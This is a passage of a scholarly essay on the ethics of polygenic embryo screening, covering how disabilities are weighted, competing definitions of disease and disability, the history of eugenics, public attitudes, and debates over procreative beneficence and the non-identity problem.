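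Widen and colleagues accept that an embryo's index would ideally be tested 40 to 70 years from now. They reply that all health advice, such as eating less cholesterol, has the same problem, and that they expect their 20 diseases still to matter in 70 years. That is a good reason to keep the diseases on the list, but a weaker reason to keep their weights unchanged. Using today's figures means assuming that treatment won't improve, or that it will improve equally for every disease, and heart disease deaths have already fallen a long way. But a company that adjusted the weights by guessing which cures were coming would add another judgment that customers could hardly check.

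### Where disability weights come from

A DALY calculation needs a disability weight for every condition, on a scale from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Most weights come from the Global Burden of Disease studies, a long-running international project that estimates how much health each country loses to each disease. The first study, in the 1990s, relied on panels of health professionals to set the weights. In one kind of question, panelists judged how many people with a disability they would have to keep alive for a year to do as much good as keeping 1,000 healthy people alive for a year. Critics objected that anyone who answered with a number above 1,000 was valuing disabled people's lives less.

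The 2010 study surveyed the public instead. Respondents were told about two imaginary people with different conditions and asked which one was healthier. Interview surveys in nine countries, including Bangladesh and the United States, and an open internet survey covered 235 health states. According to *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, each description used everyday language and no more than 35 words. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015*, which used the resulting weights, describes them as "the general public's assessment of the severity of health loss".

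Statisticians can turn these choices into a scale on which two conditions lie farther apart the more people agree about which is healthier. If nearly everyone says that a person with mild hearing loss is healthier than one with severe dementia, those conditions belong far apart. But the comparisons show only the distances between conditions, and researchers still have to decide where 0 and 1 lie. To set those points, the surveys asked some people to compare a program that saves lives with one that prevents a disease. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* cites two surveys of the general public that got answers too poor to use, and concludes that these questions are probably too complex for such surveys. In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) asked 3,994 Dutch people to make the simple comparisons and used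 a statistical method to fit the answers to the scale.

The 2010 study concluded that people in different places judge health in broadly similar ways. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, which repeated the exercise in four European countries, notes that researchers have debated how much this finding means. For *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (2016), Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues surveyed households in Lavender Hill, a poor part of Cape Town, because nobody knew whether the universal weights matched residents' views.

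The more basic objection from disability advocates is that the weights reflect outsiders' opinions. Most respondents have never had the condition they are judging, and a 35-word description of symptoms leaves out how someone has adapted, what work they do and whether the local buses have ramps. The Global Burden of Disease studies apply the same weight in every country, although losing the use of one's legs is much more limiting in a city without ramps or elevators. Astral Codex Ten describes the companies' health scores as using "patient-rated quality of life", but if a company takes its weights from these surveys, the ratings come mainly from the public.

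Asking patients would answer part of this objection, but a patient usually knows one or two conditions well and can't compare hundreds, and people with advanced dementia can't answer at all. Governments also use DALYs to decide which diseases should get money. If patients who had adapted well rated their condition as hardly any loss, its weight would fall, and so might the budget for treating it.

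Someone who says that a hearing person is healthier than a deaf person has answered a question about health. The survey didn't cover whether the deaf person has a worse life, which depends on what makes a life go well, or whether deafness is a reason to transfer a different embryo. A health ministry uses the resulting weight to argue for helping people who have a condition. Accepting that use doesn't commit anyone to using the same weight in an embryo index to lower the chance that someone with the condition will be born.

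### Who should set the weights

Defenders of the index reply that any ranking needs weights. A couple who choose by breast cancer risk alone give every other disease a weight of zero. A couple who read a table of risks and follow their instinct also weigh diseases against each other, though they couldn't say by how much. A published formula at least lets a critic object to the weight for schizophrenia and calculate how changing it would alter the ranking. Jukarainen and colleagues assume that DALYs are valid, while noting that others dispute this, and suggest that DALYs could help people weigh different genetic risks in embryo screening.

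The argument is sound, but it supports only making the weights explicit, not any particular set of weights. It also holds only if patients are told the weights, since a patient who receives only a final score can't contest them. A precise-looking number may also be harder to question than a doctor's hunch.

Parents could set the weights themselves, and some already do. The LessWrong reader says parents either set firm cutoffs or build a weighted spreadsheet. Orchid's guide leaves the weighing to each couple, and Treff and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that patients may care more about some diseases than others. Parents know their families and will raise the child, so they have a better claim to choose than a company does. Their weights would also differ from family to family, whereas a company's default would influence many families' choices at once.

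But most parents have never had schizophrenia or Crohn's disease either, and the child who may live with the result can't be consulted. Choosing twenty weights is also a lot to ask of people in the middle of fertility treatment, so many couples would probably keep the company's defaults.

Parents might also consider traits other than disease. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos. When asked in general terms, people are more comfortable with screening for disease than for traits such as intelligence, but participants in this study avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. The choices were hypothetical, and real patients might behave differently. Still, it is hard to say which answer a company should use if it wants to follow parents'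 values, since the same people may give low IQ little weight in a questionnaire and a lot of weight when they compare two embryos.

A company could make the choice easier for parents, without making it for them, by reporting how much the weights would have to change for a different embryo to rank first. In the invented example, the couple would only have to decide whether schizophrenia is more than three times as bad as heart disease. They would not need to settle on exact weights if the same embryo ranked first under every plausible set. If a small change reversed the order, they would know that the two embryos had nearly equal scores.

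## What makes a condition a defect

Any set of weights starts from a list of conditions that count against an embryo. In the early twentieth century, governments wrote similar lists into law and applied them to living people. A Virginia law of 1924 let state institutions sterilize residents they judged to have hereditary insanity, epilepsy or "feeble-mindedness". The law's test case was Carrie Buck, a teenager whose foster parents had sent her away after she became pregnant, by her own account through rape. Witnesses for the state claimed that Buck, her mother and her baby were all mentally defective. The evidence about the baby was a social worker's impression of her at about seven months old. She later made the honor roll at school, before dying at eight. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", and the US Supreme Court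 upheld the law by eight votes to one.

Eugenics was a movement that sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. In Germany, doctors sterilized about 400,000 people under a 1933 law that listed conditions including schizophrenia, Huntington's disease and hereditary deafness. Supporters of eugenics believed that biology supported them. In *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, Houtz and Mueller (2025) describe how the biologist Charles Davenport's 1911 book on heredity blamed "defective" genes for many forms of intellectual disability. But officials also called people feeble-minded because they were poor or had children outside marriage.

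In an IVF clinic, the parents choose and nobody is sterilized. But companies still have to decide which conditions to report as risks, and laws that allow testing only for serious conditions depend on a similar decision. Philosophers have tried to find a better basis for these decisions than the prejudices of the day.

### Four definitions

*Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) defines disease as a matter of biological fact. A body part's normal function is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in people of the same sex and age group, as the heart does by pumping blood. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below the efficiency typical of that group. Boorse also counts limits caused by the environment, so lung irritation from polluted air is a disease even if everyone has it. Whether anyone minds the condition doesn't matter, so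 cowpox was a disease even when it protected people from smallpox. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield objects that a harmless dysfunction isn't a medical disorder. *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (Boorse, 2024) defends leaving harm out of the definition.

The social model separates impairment from disability. An impairment is a feature of someone's body or mind, such as paralyzed legs. Disability is the disadvantage that society adds, through stairs without ramps, prejudice or a lack of support. Mike Oliver, a British professor, named the model in 1983 in a book for social workers. Houtz and Mueller point out that the model was meant to draw attention to oppression and was never a complete theory of disabled people's lives. Pain and fatigue, for example, would remain even in a fair society.

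In *Disability*, Savulescu and Kahane (2011) propose a welfarist definition. A disability is any stable physical or psychological feature, normal or not, that significantly lowers a person's well-being in given circumstances, not counting the effects of prejudice. On this definition everyone has disabilities, since everyone has some lasting feature that makes a good life harder. Asthma and short sight are mild examples, and poor impulse control may be worse than a missing arm. They even accept that a man whose IQ fell from 160 to 140 after heart surgery could have acquired a minor disability.

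Under this definition, a condition counts as a disability only if it is bad for the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* rejects the definition for examining how disability affects well-being, because the definition already contains the answer. Savulescu and Kahane would say that there is still an open question, since researchers now have to find out whether a condition such as deafness is a disability at all.

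The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that disability is a way of being different and is not in itself bad. Barnes (2009) says a disabled person has a minority body in the way that an African American belongs to a minority race. She accepts that disabled people miss out on some things, but she distinguishes being locally worse off from being worse off overall, as Magnusson (2025) explains in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*. A deaf person is locally worse off because they can't enjoy music, but other goods, such as taking full part in a rich signed language, may make up for this, making the effect of deafness on their life as a whole neutral or even positive. Unlike a strict social model, Barnes's view doesn't require that every disadvantage come from society.

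### Five conditions

The table applies each definition to five conditions that an embryo test might report or predict.

| Condition | Normal function | Social model | Welfarist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay-Sachs disease | Disease | Impairment causes nearly all the harm | Severe disability | Bad overall, so an exception |
| Deafness | Disease everywhere | Disability where society creates barriers | Usually a disability, trivial for some people | Locally worse off, perhaps not overall |
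| Autism | Depends on whether a mental function fails | Barriers matter, more for some people than others | Varies from person to person | A difference, if the view extends to minds |
| Short stature | Normal variation, unless a function fails | Barriers and prejudice | Mild at most | A difference |
| Raised risk of schizophrenia | Not a disease | No impairment yet | Depends on the wording | No disability yet |

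A child with the usual form of Tay-Sachs disease lacks a working enzyme, and a fatty substance builds up in the nerve cells. The baby seems healthy for several months, then gradually loses the ability to sit, see and swallow, and usually dies by about age five. Better access or kinder attitudes could not prevent this. If defenders of the social model reply that it was never meant for such cases, they need another theory to identify the impairments that are bad in themselves. Magnusson, who has considerable sympathy with disability advocates, says that Tay-Sachs undeniably lowers well-being. Anyone who holds that disability is mere difference has to make an exception for Tay-Sachs too, and the obvious reason is the welfarist one, that the disease makes the child's life go worse.

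The definitions disagree more sharply about deafness. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, about 1 in 155 babies was born deaf in the late nineteenth century. According to Magnusson, many hearing islanders knew sign language and generally saw deafness as a harmless difference. By Boorse's definition, a deaf islander with plenty of friends and work still had a disease, because their ears didn't do what human ears typically do. Boorse can accept this, since calling something a disease doesn't imply that it is bad or needs treatment. But then calling deafness a disease doesn't by itself give parents a reason to avoid it. They would also have to believe that it makes a child's life worse, which biology can't settle.

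The island is the social model's best example, though even there a deaf person could not hear music or a shout of warning. Savulescu and Kahane imagine a deaf person who fails to hear an approaching tiger. Society could install visual tiger alarms, but if we blame society for every harm that some conceivable arrangement would prevent, we have to blame it for all harm. They think deafness is a disability for most people in the world as it is, but that it might be trivial for someone who lives entirely within a well-resourced deaf community. For a deaf adult whose life is built around being deaf, becoming able to hear could itself be a kind of disability. Under the welfarist definition, the same embryo's deafness can therefore be a disability in one town and hardly one in another, so the parents have to guess where the child will spend its life.

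Some parents prefer a deaf child. Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a deaf American couple, chose a sperm donor whose family had five generations of inherited deafness, and their son was born in 2001. Savulescu and Kahane cite a survey of 190 US clinics in which 5% had let parents select an embryo with a condition usually regarded as a disability. For parents like these, normal hearing or average height was a reason to reject an embryo.

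Critics of the difference view ask why, if deafness is neutral overall, it would be wrong to deafen a hearing baby. Its defenders can reply that nobody should make drastic changes to another person's body without a strong reason, even when the result is no worse. That seems a fair answer for the baby, but it doesn't apply to choosing a deaf embryo, because selection doesn't change anyone's body. Defenders therefore have to accept that choosing a deaf embryo over a hearing one can be as innocent as the reverse. Many people find that hard to believe, including some who would happily have lived on Martha's Vineyard when its hearing residents commonly used sign language.

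Autism is difficult for all four definitions because the word covers such different lives. Some autistic people never speak and need constant care, while others work as programmers or professors and regard autism as part of who they are. Boorse's 1977 paper leaves out mental health, so applying it to autism would require an account of the mind's normal functions. The social model also developed around physical disability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability*. It fits an autistic programmer who can do the job but fails the interview much better than it fits a child who bangs their head against the wall. The welfarist definition gives a different answer for each person, which seems right, but an embryo has no life yet to examine, so parents would have to rely on averages across the whole range of autistic people.

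Parents who select against a condition might also lose traits they value. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2026) quotes a warning that selecting against autism and several psychiatric conditions may also select against creativity and cognitive ability, because some of the same variants are involved.

A definition of disease based on normal function can classify two people differently even when they face the same disadvantages. Suppose two boys will both grow to five feet, one because his body makes too little growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. By Boorse's definition, only the boy with the hormone deficiency has a disease, although both have the same trouble reaching high shelves and strangers treat them the same. Boorse concedes that shortness can lower someone's quality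 of life far more than a minor allergy, which does count as a disease. Savulescu and Kahane say that the cause of a person's height makes no difference to well-being.

The social model can easily explain why short people are at a disadvantage, but it has to start from an impairment. In 1976, the British activists whose ideas led to the model defined impairment as lacking a limb or having a "defective" limb or bodily mechanism. Their definition kept the idea of a defect but moved it from disability to impairment.

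The welfarist definition has difficulty with prejudice. If it counted prejudice, dark skin would be a disability in a racist country, so Savulescu and Kahane have good reason to exclude it. They doubt that even achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, reduces quality of life much once prejudice is set aside. This seems too optimistic, since the condition often narrows the spinal canal and can lead to pain and surgery. But the child will still grow up with the prejudice. A parent who wants to spare a son jokes and lost promotions has a reason that concerns his well-being, and under the definition, that reason simply doesn't count as one about disability.

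Of the five conditions, a raised risk of schizophrenia matters most for polygenic embryo screening. Boorse distinguishes a disease from a tendency to develop one. Everyone with an appendix can get appendicitis, but having an appendix is not a disease. By his account, an embryo with a bad schizophrenia score is healthy, and so is nearly every embryo that polygenic screening ranks last. If only disease justified rejecting an embryo, companies could sell almost no polygenic screening.

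Whether welfarists would count a high risk score as a disability depends on which version of their definition they use. In their summary, Savulescu and Kahane call a state a disability if it makes a worse life more likely, which would include a raised risk. Their full definition requires the state to lead to a significant reduction in well-being. If a high score doubles the usual 0.87% risk of schizophrenia, more than 98 in 100 people with that score will never develop it, and the raised risk will not have lowered their well-being. Averaged over everyone with the score, the added risk takes away about six or seven weeks of life, using Orchid's estimate of 14.5 years lost per case. That figure leaves out the years of illness, which many families fear more, but it is still a small loss to call a disability.

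### How disabled people rate their lives

Much of the disagreement over deafness and similar conditions would disappear if everyone agreed on how well disabled people's lives go. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed people with serious, lasting disabilities and reported in 1999 that 54% described their quality of life as good or excellent. They called this the disability paradox, because most outsiders expect such lives to be bad. When Brian Skotko and colleagues surveyed 284 people with Down syndrome in 2011, nearly 99% said they were happy with their lives. The researchers found the respondents through Down syndrome organizations, so these people may have had more support than most others with the condition.

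Studies that follow the same people over time are less encouraging. In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas found in annual German and British surveys that life satisfaction fell when people became disabled and, on average, recovered little in the years that followed.

These results may be less contradictory than they look. Lucas studied people who had lost abilities they used to have, while someone born deaf or with Down syndrome has no such loss to adapt to. Lucas's findings therefore have little bearing on a child born deaf. They are more relevant to the diseases in a polygenic report, such as schizophrenia or the complications of diabetes, because these usually begin after years of good health.

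The dispute over adaptation is about what a disabled person's high rating of her life means. A woman who has used a wheelchair for ten years may have found new work and new pleasures that she values as much as the old ones. She may instead have lowered her expectations, as people do in poverty, and feel content with less than she could have had. Or she may use the scale differently, so that "8 out of 10" now means a good day for someone in her position. Her rating shows that the disability has done her little overall harm only if the first explanation is correct.

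Savulescu and Kahane add that equal happiness would settle the matter only if well-being consisted entirely of feeling good. They also argue that if disabled people already fare as well as others, as disability advocates say, it is hard to claim that prejudice seriously disadvantages them.

Neither injustice nor adaptation justifies ignoring how disabled people rate their own lives. A person can live well and still be treated unjustly, as many contented members of other minorities have been. Everyone adapts, and nobody dismisses a father's satisfaction with family life because he has got used to not traveling. Nondisabled people are judging a life they have only imagined, which also weakens the surveys behind disability weights. Self-ratings are most reasonably treated as good evidence about conditions whose bearers can describe their lives, such as deafness or achondroplasia. They provide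 parents with no evidence about Tay-Sachs, and the surveys often miss the people worst affected by autism or schizophrenia.

### A continuum without a natural line

A test for Tay-Sachs separates embryos with two faulty copies of the gene, which will almost certainly develop the disease, from those with one or none, which will not. Parents may disagree about whether to act on the result, but they don't have to decide where the condition begins.

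Nearly every result in polygenic embryo screening is a matter of degree, with no clear division between normal and abnormal. Boorse admits that for any continuous quantity, the distance below average at which functioning becomes abnormal "can only be conventionally chosen". He thought this rarely mattered, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. Doust, Walker and Rogers argue in *Current dilemmas in defining the boundaries of disease* that the problem is already serious in ordinary medicine. They conclude from examples including chronic kidney disease and heart attack that Boorse's theory gives doctors too little guidance on where to draw the line.

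A ranking also puts one embryo last even when every embryo has good prospects. Suppose two couples each have five embryos and rank them using the type 2 diabetes score with an r² of 0.21. One couple's average score is lower than that of 84% of couples, and the other's is higher than that of 84%. The low-risk couple's last-ranked embryo would typically have a diabetes risk of about 19%, and the high-risk couple's first-ranked embryo would have a risk of about 16%. These risks are nearly the same, and both are slightly below the population's 19.9%, but only the high-risk couple's embryo would be chosen first. If being passed over makes a risk a defect, then whether an embryo has a defect depends on its siblings.

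In *The Concept of Harm and the Significance of Normality* (2012), Kahane and Savulescu ask why most people regard blindness as a serious harm but see no misfortune in having an IQ below 160 or dying before 130, when in any of these cases the person could in principle have had a better life. They argue that biological normality can't explain the difference, because evolution has no moral authority. Numerical cutoffs don't help much either, since psychologists usually put the line for intellectual disability at an IQ of 70 but could as easily have put it at 85.

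They answer that whether an ability is common matters indirectly. Blindness helps explain why someone fares worse than most people around them, but lacking telepathy does not, because nobody has it. What counts as a harm therefore depends on the alternatives people take for granted.

Embryo selection changes those alternatives. A couple with five embryos and a report from Herasight or Nucleus compares each possible child with four possible siblings rather than with people in general, and one of those siblings may have a predicted IQ a few points higher. An ordinary IQ, which nobody would call a misfortune in a child already born, can then become a reason against an embryo. The welfarist definition can't rule this out, because it doesn't treat average ability as special. Its supporters can say only that a few IQ points probably make little difference to how a life goes. To support that claim,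 they need a theory of what makes a life go well, and *Well-being and enhancement* (2025) criticizes the welfarist approach for offering practical guidance without one.

A company could report only risks above some threshold, which would reserve the word "risk" for unusual results. But someone would have to choose the threshold, and using it would lose most of the calculated benefit of screening.

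### Where the public draws the line

Most people distinguish health conditions from other traits. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,435 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. Of the respondents, 77% approved of selecting embryos by their risk of physical illness and 72% by their risk of psychiatric illness, but only 36% approved of selection for behavioral traits and 30% for physical traits. Among specific conditions and traits, 76.5% approved of screening for schizophrenia, though a raised risk of it isn't a disease by Boorse's definition, while 37% approved of screening for intelligence and 19% for skin color.

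The line between disease and trait is less clear when people talk about particular cases. Cohn and colleagues describe interviews in which clinicians and patients brought up achondroplasia when discussing physical traits, and autism or Down syndrome when discussing intelligence. The distinction still affects how people judge the technology. Barlevy, Furrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Eugenics and polygenic embryo screening* that Americans who disapproved of screening for traits were especially likely to worry about eugenics, and that the link was weaker for those who disapproved of screening for diseases.

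The newest large survey suggests that the line matters less once people have the results. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026) found in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* that Americans avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Roughly half of the participants said which tests they would want, and the rest chose between pairs of embryos. The table uses figures from the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*.

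| Raised risk | Would test for it | Fall in the embryo's chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behavior | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

Of the four outcomes, only vision impairment is usually called a disability, and it counted least against an embryo. Antisocial behavior, which isn't a medical condition, counted almost twice as much. A sample of 623 people in China showed a similar pattern. Participants seem to have judged how much each outcome would affect the person or those around them, rather than whether it was medical.

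That is roughly what a welfarist would recommend, and Savulescu was the study's senior author. The journal accepted the design before the team collected data, which limits the room for bias. A bigger weakness is that the study presented every risk in the same clear format, as if scores predicted antisocial behavior as well as they predict heart disease. It also asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier surveys asked about selecting for high IQ. Many people who would never select for high IQ may still want to avoid low IQ, even though a clinic would use the same score for both and often choose the same embryo.

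Approval also depends on whether people have just considered the possible problems. Furrer and colleagues showed a separate group of 192 people a list of 13 such problems, including false expectations and the promotion of eugenics, either before or after asking for their opinions. Approval was 71% among those who saw the list afterward and 43% among those who saw it first. Most of the difference came from more people being unsure, and disapproval was only about 3 points higher. Many people apparently have no settled view. The EPPC (2025), a conservative American think tank, found that four in five respondents had at least some concerns about how embryo screening could be used, though most of them could still approve of it.

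The American majority view is not universal. In *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* (2026), about 55% of the Muslim undergraduates surveyed rejected polygenic embryo screening and 20.5% accepted it. One student said that people should not screen embryos against the will of Allah, while another welcomed the technology as long as it did not conflict with religion.

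A company can use surveys like these to learn which conditions its customers will treat as defects, but a majority can be wrong about what should count as one. In 1937, ten years after *Buck v. Bell*, about two thirds of Americans polled by *Fortune* magazine favored sterilizing "mental defectives".

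## Whether parents should choose the child expected to fare best

Someone can agree that a condition makes life worse but deny that parents should avoid it when choosing an embryo. Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 for a principle of procreative beneficence, under which couples should select, from the children they could have, the child expected to have the best life, or at least a life as good as the others'. The principle applies to intelligence as well as disease, and Savulescu would allow parents to select for such traits even if this increased social inequality.

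Savulescu and Guy Kahane restated the principle in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (2009). Couples who have decided to have a child, they wrote, have "a significant moral reason" to select the one whose genes give it the highest expected well-being. An embryo gets no credit for being normal. The argument has four parts:

1. It makes sense to compare how well different possible lives would go.
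2. Genetic information tells parents something about how well a child's life would go.
3. Parents have a moral reason to prefer the better life, even if choosing the other would harm nobody.
4. Other reasons can outweigh this one, such as the mother's health or the interests of people already alive.

The view that parents should choose the child expected to fare best does not imply that people should have children, or that governments should force anyone to select embryos. Savulescu has defended the right of deaf couples to choose a deaf child.

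### Two embryos and the non-identity problem

Suppose a couple has two embryos, and a test shows that one will develop a painful bowel disease at about thirty but should otherwise have a good life. They transfer that embryo anyway and have a daughter, Beth. When Beth falls ill, can she complain that her parents harmed her?

To harm someone usually means to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If Beth's parents had chosen the other embryo, they would have had a different daughter, Anna, and Beth would not have existed. As long as Beth's life is worth living, her parents' choice did not make her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in a 1984 book. It depends on the view that a person could have come only from the particular egg and sperm she came from, which *Exploring Repro‐Timing Harm and Benefit* (2025) calls the origin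 view.

The same reasoning applies to benefits. Choosing Anna doesn't spare her a bowel disease, because she was never going to have one. A company that offers to lower "your child's" risk of diabetes is offering to help parents choose a different child with a lower risk.

A child can still have two kinds of complaint. She can complain of having been brought into existence if her life is so bad that it isn't worth living, as may be true with Tay-Sachs disease. She can also complain about anything her parents did to her that she could have existed without, such as damage from a biopsy or a miserable upbringing.

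Most people still think the couple had a reason to choose Anna. Similarly, almost everyone would advise a woman with rubella to wait a few months before conceiving, because the infection can leave a baby deaf and blind if the mother has it early in pregnancy. They would advise this even though waiting doesn't help the child she would have had, since she will have a different child from a different egg.

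Defenders of procreative beneficence explain this with impersonal reasons, which come from comparing outcomes rather than what happens to one person. Feng quotes Parfit's version in *A Rights-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, which says that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome where those who live have a lower quality of life is worse. The couple will have one daughter either way, so a world with Beth is worse than a world with Anna, although it's worse for nobody in particular.

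Some philosophers would rather not rely on an impersonal reason. Gardner (2014), in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that parents can harm a child even if her life is well worth living. One way to support this is to define harm as causing someone to be in a bad state, even if she would not otherwise have been better off. By this definition, Beth's parents harmed her by causing her to exist with the disease. But all parents cause their children to have some illness and pain, so Anna's parents would harm her too, and parents choosing between the two would need to compare the harms. Parfit (2017) instead argued that a good life benefits the person who gets it, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. Anna would then benefit more from existing than Beth would. For a couple choosing between two embryos, this leads to the same advice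 as the impersonal reason.

### How much an impersonal reason counts

The third part of the argument, that parents have a moral reason to prefer the better life, is the most open to attack. Anyone who believes that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody must either reject this claim or show that choosing the worse life harms someone. The philosopher Rebecca Bennett argued in 2009 that when no child would be worse off, wanting the healthier of two possible children is a preference with no moral force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that utilitarians have an easy reply, because they already judge acts by the total well-being that results. Others have to decide whether they are more confident in their judgment about the rubella case or in their belief that every wrong has a victim.

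One can accept impersonal reasons and still think them weak. In *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability*, Wilkinson (2026) discusses spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Untreated infants with the classic form usually die in their first year, and a gene therapy costs about $2 million. Suppose a health service could afford either to treat one baby or to help a couple select an unaffected embryo. On the no-difference view, preventing a case by selection counts as much as treating an equally severe one. On a two-tier view, benefits to a particular person count for more. Wilkinson concludes that the special priority doctors give to people who are badly off should apply only when a decision affects particular individuals, and that impartial principles should apply alongside it.

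A weak reason is enough to choose Anna over Beth if the embryos are otherwise equal and choosing Anna burdens no one. It may not justify another round of hormone injections, because the woman who has them already exists and her burden counts for more on the two-tier view.

Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, accuses Savulescu of confusing a reason with an obligation. Savulescu compares the "should" in his principle to the one in "you should stop smoking." Sparrow replies that the smoking "should" can be just practical advice, which has no force for a smoker who prefers cigarettes to a long life. If the principle is also just advice, parents who would rather leave the matter to chance can ignore it. If it states a moral obligation, parents who don't choose the best child do wrong, which Sparrow thinks is far too demanding. Nobody blames parents for spending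 some of their income on themselves, or for failing to teach a child English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish.

The 2009 restatement answers part of this. A "significant moral reason" carries moral weight but doesn't always create an obligation, and teaching a child four languages demands far more of parents than picking one tested embryo instead of another. But this answer makes the principle much less striking, because it has clear consequences only when selection demands very little of parents and becomes one consideration among many as the burden grows.

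### Whether possible lives have a ranking

Sparrow also disputes the claim that parents can compare lives, testing four accounts of what makes a life go best. If pleasure does, parents should choose the embryo whose brain chemistry would make for the most cheerful person. If getting what one wants does, they should prefer a child with little ambition or curiosity, because that child will be easy to satisfy. Sparrow finds both results absurd. A list of goods such as love, wisdom and beauty is more plausible, but there may be no common scale for weighing one against another. Counting the options open to a child has the same difficulty, since someone might have the build of a champion jockey or of a champion basketball player, but not both.

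Defenders don't need a complete ranking. All of these accounts agree that years of psychosis or chronic pain usually make a life worse, and the wording "at least as good" allows for ties. This reply is convincing when two embryos differ in one serious disease, but it is less helpful with a typical polygenic report. Polyakov, Amor and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection*, ask how parents are to choose between an embryo with a 5% chance of type 2 diabetes by age 50 and one with a 10% chance of Alzheimer's by age 80. A combined health index can rank the two, but only after someone has chosen how much weight each disease gets. If there is no fact about which life would be better, the principle permits either choice and gives the parents no guidance.

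Sparrow adds that if scientists identified the best possible embryo, the principle would require all parents to implant clones of it. Couples choosing among five of their own embryos are far from that situation, but the example shows that variety among people has no value in itself under the principle. Anyone who values variety has to treat it as a separate reason that outweighs the principle.

### Traits that prejudice rewards

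In a racist society, dark-skinned children can expect harder lives than light-skinned ones. Sparrow argues that the principle would then oblige parents to select for light skin if they could, and for heterosexuality in a homophobic society if genes made that possible. Savulescu accepts that the principle seems to lead this way, but he replies that where parents prefer boys, the surplus would eventually make it harder for boys to find partners, which would offset their advantage. He also argues that the right response to discrimination is to reform society without criticizing parents for the children they choose.

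The first reply doesn't work for skin color. Sparrow points out that a minority doesn't gain power or privileges by shrinking, and that its remaining members may well be treated worse, which would give the next parents an even stronger reason to select. The second reply doesn't settle what parents ought to do in the meantime. Sparrow concludes that parents have no obligation to take a disadvantage into account when it comes from systematic injustice.

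A defender could borrow that exception, but would have to admit that expected well-being isn't all that matters in the choice. The defender could also say that the harm to an oppressed group outweighs the reason to select. This is consistent with the 2009 version, but it still leaves parents with some moral reason to avoid having a dark-skinned child, and many people would deny that parents have any such reason.

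Sex selection is a less hypothetical case, because any clinic that counts an embryo's chromosomes can see its sex. Polyakov and colleagues note that, of the diseases Orchid listed in 2022, schizophrenia, heart disease, atrial fibrillation, stroke, prostate cancer and type 2 diabetes are more common in males, and only breast cancer and Alzheimer's are more common in females. They think choosing a girl would probably lower overall risk more than choosing by polygenic score. Parents who followed the principle using disease risks alone would therefore often choose girls, while parents worried about sexism might choose boys.

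### Welcoming the child who comes

Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman, who wrote on disability and ethics, object to the attitude behind selection. They argue that good parents are ready to welcome whatever child they get, and that a couple who reject an embryo because of one trait let that trait stand for the whole person. The philosopher Michael Sandel makes a related objection to genetic enhancement. He argues that parenthood teaches "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William May, and that parents who try to master the mystery of birth lose some of that openness.

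This objection avoids the non-identity problem because it doesn't depend on showing that a child is worse off. Wasserman (2009) argues that the wrong in causing someone to exist with an unavoidable harm is neither an ordinary violation of rights nor a lack of beneficence. If the wrong lies in the parents' reasons instead, parents could choose Beth without doing wrong, and could do wrong in choosing Anna if they wanted a child mainly as an achievement.

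Defenders reply that parents can choose carefully before birth and love the child unconditionally afterward. Sandel does not object to treating a sick child, and hoping for a healthy one seems compatible with welcoming whoever arrives. IVF patients also can't leave everything to chance, since somebody has to decide which embryo to transfer first.

American IVF patients and fertility doctors seem to hold both ideals. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic embryo screening* (2026), people in one interview study described selection as what responsible parents do to protect a child from suffering, but also called unconditional love a defining feature of a good parent. The article warns that wanting the best for a child can turn into wanting the "best" child. That danger seems greater when parents rank embryos by predicted IQ than when a woman whose brother had schizophrenia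 chooses the embryo with the lowest risk of it. She fears a particular illness, and it would be unfair to call her motive a wish for mastery.

### The child's open future

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, argued that children have a right to an open future, so parents should not close off important choices before the child is old enough to make them. For embryo selection, this right gives parents a competing reason of the kind that the fourth part of Savulescu's argument allows. But selection alone rarely closes off important choices. Selecting an embryo for an extra inch or two of expected height does not commit the child to playing basketball, and that child could not have had a different genome.

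How parents use the scores afterward is more worrying. Ishii (2026) points out in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that a predicted trait may not appear without the right upbringing. Parents who trust the score too much may neglect the diet, exercise or teaching that the child needs. Others may impose a strict regime to make the prediction come true, which a teenager may resent and refuse to follow. The child may also not want to know about a raised risk of Alzheimer's that the parents learned of before the pregnancy. Cohn and colleagues found that concern in only three of the 54 articles they reviewed.

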